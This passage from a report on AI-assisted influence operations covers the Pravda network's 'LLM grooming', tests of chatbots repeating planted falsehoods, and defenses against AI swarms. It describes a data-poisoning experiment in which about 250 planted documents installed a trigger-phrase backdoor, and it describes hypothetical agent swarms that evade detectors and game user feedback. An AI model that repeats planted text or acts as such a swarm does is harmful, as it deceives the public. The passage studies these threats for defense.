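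Some operators do not switch to other models. FOX 5 NY's *How China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to sway Americans on 2 issues* quotes the observation that the operators were using American AI to attack American AI, although Chinese models were available. The Russian and Iranian operators hid their location to reach ChatGPT. Convenience seems to matter to them, but this evidence is one-sided because OpenAI cannot see the operators who left or never came.

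Exposure probably hurts an operator more than the ban does. The people behind Dark Clark can write their reports with another model tomorrow, but they cannot easily rebuild a research center whose employees now know who was paying them. AI companies are therefore more useful for detecting deception than for keeping operators from using AI.

### When a chatbot repeats planted text

The Pravda network, the pro-Russian operation whose fake accounts IFTAS tracked on Mastodon, may be trying to influence chatbots directly. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated in early 2025 that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. Schroeder and colleagues note that the sites copy articles across hundreds of domains, are awkward to use and attract few human visitors. They conclude that the sites are mainly meant for the software that collects text for AI models, and they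 call the tactic "LLM grooming", after the large language models behind chatbots.

Planted text can reach a chatbot's answers through training data or web search. If a company trains a model on the text, the model may repeat it until the company trains a new one. If the chatbot finds the text while searching the web, removing the page from the search results solves the problem at once.

Three tests from 2025 measured how often chatbots repeat or cite such material. In March, NewsGuard took 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread and tested ten leading chatbots on each with a neutral question, a prompt that assumed the claim was true, and a request to write something promoting it. The chatbots repeated the false claim in a third of their 450 answers.

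In August, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues published *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a test of four chatbots on 13 questions. Only 5% of the 416 answers repeated a false claim. In October, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue published the third test, which covered Russian state-linked sources in general. Its researchers put 300 questions about the war in Ukraine to four chatbots in five languages.

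| Test | Answers that repeated a false claim | Answers that cited the sources in question |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 33% | 12% (Pravda network) |
| Alyukov and colleagues, August 2025 | 5% | 8% (Pravda network) |
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue, October 2025 | Not measured | 18% (Russian state-linked sources) |

Much of the gap between 33% and 5% probably comes from differences in the questions. Two of NewsGuard's three versions pushed the chatbot toward the falsehood, so its results show what a determined user can extract but overstate what an ordinary user will see. Similarly, the chatbots the institute tested cited Russian state-linked sources in about a tenth of answers to neutral questions and about a quarter of answers to the most loaded ones.

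Alyukov and colleagues found that the chatbots cited Pravda sites mainly on narrow subjects that reliable outlets had hardly covered, a gap researchers call a data void. If the Pravda network published 200 copies of one story, they would make up about 4% of the pages a search could find on a subject covered by 5,000 other pages, but 98% on a subject covered by only five. Search engines discount duplicates and favor reputable sites, so the copies' share of actual results would be lower, but the flood would still matter far more on the thinly covered subject.

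None of the three tests shows that flooding caused the chatbots' answers. The Pravda sites copy Russian state media and Telegram channels, so a chatbot could have picked up the same claim from the originals. To isolate the effect, researchers would have to compare models trained with and without the planted text.

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models of several sizes on data that contained planted documents. About 250 documents were enough to make every model produce gibberish in response to a certain phrase, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. An attacker may therefore need a fixed number of documents rather than a fixed share of the web. But the trigger phrase appeared nowhere in the clean text, so nothing there contradicted the planted behavior, which resembles a data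 void. The experiment is much weaker evidence about subjects such as the war in Ukraine, where the training data includes millions of accurate pages.

All these tests used models that their makers have since replaced, so the rates are out of date. The problem of data voids is likely to last longer, because a newer model that searches the web still depends on what it finds there.

An AI company can protect all its users at once by dropping the Pravda sites from its chatbot's searches. Companies already differ in such choices. For example, ChatGPT and Google's products handled the imitation local news sites of the 2026 midterms differently. But a block on known sites misses copies that carry no trace of where they came from, such as the Pravda-linked posts on Mastodon and Bluesky. Blocking also doesn't make up for missing reporting. A chatbot, like the AI programs that write Community Notes,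 has nothing accurate to cite until somebody has reported the story.

### Defenses against swarms of AI agents

Banning accounts and blocking sites work best against operations with a recognizable source. Schroeder and colleagues expect malicious AI swarms to be harder to identify. Agents in a swarm can vary their wording and schedules to avoid looking alike, and test which messages work. The researchers' main proposals cover platforms, models and the exchange of evidence between institutions.

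Platforms would run detectors continuously, and outsiders would audit them. The detectors would look for statistically unlikely coordination, whether or not the posts are true, so nobody would have to act as a central judge of truth. Regulators could enforce this by barring noncompliant platforms from advertising markets or app stores. Users could also turn on an "AI shield" that labels or hides posts likely to come from a swarm. The researchers acknowledge that attackers would learn to imitate real grassroots campaigns, and that a swarm could corrupt the feedback from users' shields by approving its own posts and flagging its opponents'. They also warn that a government could use badly designed rules to punish platforms selectively.

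AI developers would run standardized tests of how persuasive their models are. The results would depend largely on how the tests were designed, as the gap between Hackenburg and colleagues' debates and Velez and colleagues' eight-week experiment suggests. Tests would matter most for models with downloadable weights, because a developer cannot recall a model once people have copied it.

The third proposal is a shared observatory, where researchers and other organizations would pool evidence about influence operations. In the Iranian case, a common list of invented names would have let an editor look up "Michael Harrison" after Meta came across him in March, months before OpenAI's announcement. But such a list would also be a new chokepoint, because a real freelancer listed by mistake could lose work at every outlet that consulted it.

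Such swarms are still mostly a forecast. In October 2026, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*) found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were conducting influence operations at scale. They distinguish swarms from two simpler practices, which are using AI to produce content and running a set of fake personas from one center. They expect mixed operations to come first, with people supplying local knowledge, contacts and judgment, and AI supplying volume, translation and variety. Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines both fit that description, although Dark Clark used AI for little more than paperwork.

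Their paper concerns Africa, where a swarm would reach fewer people directly. In 2025, 36% of people in the region used the internet, compared with 74% worldwide, and radio was the most widely used source of news. But many of the journalists, officials and teachers who pass news on to everyone else are online. Someone who heard a planted story on the radio would not see a warning label that a platform later added to the original post.
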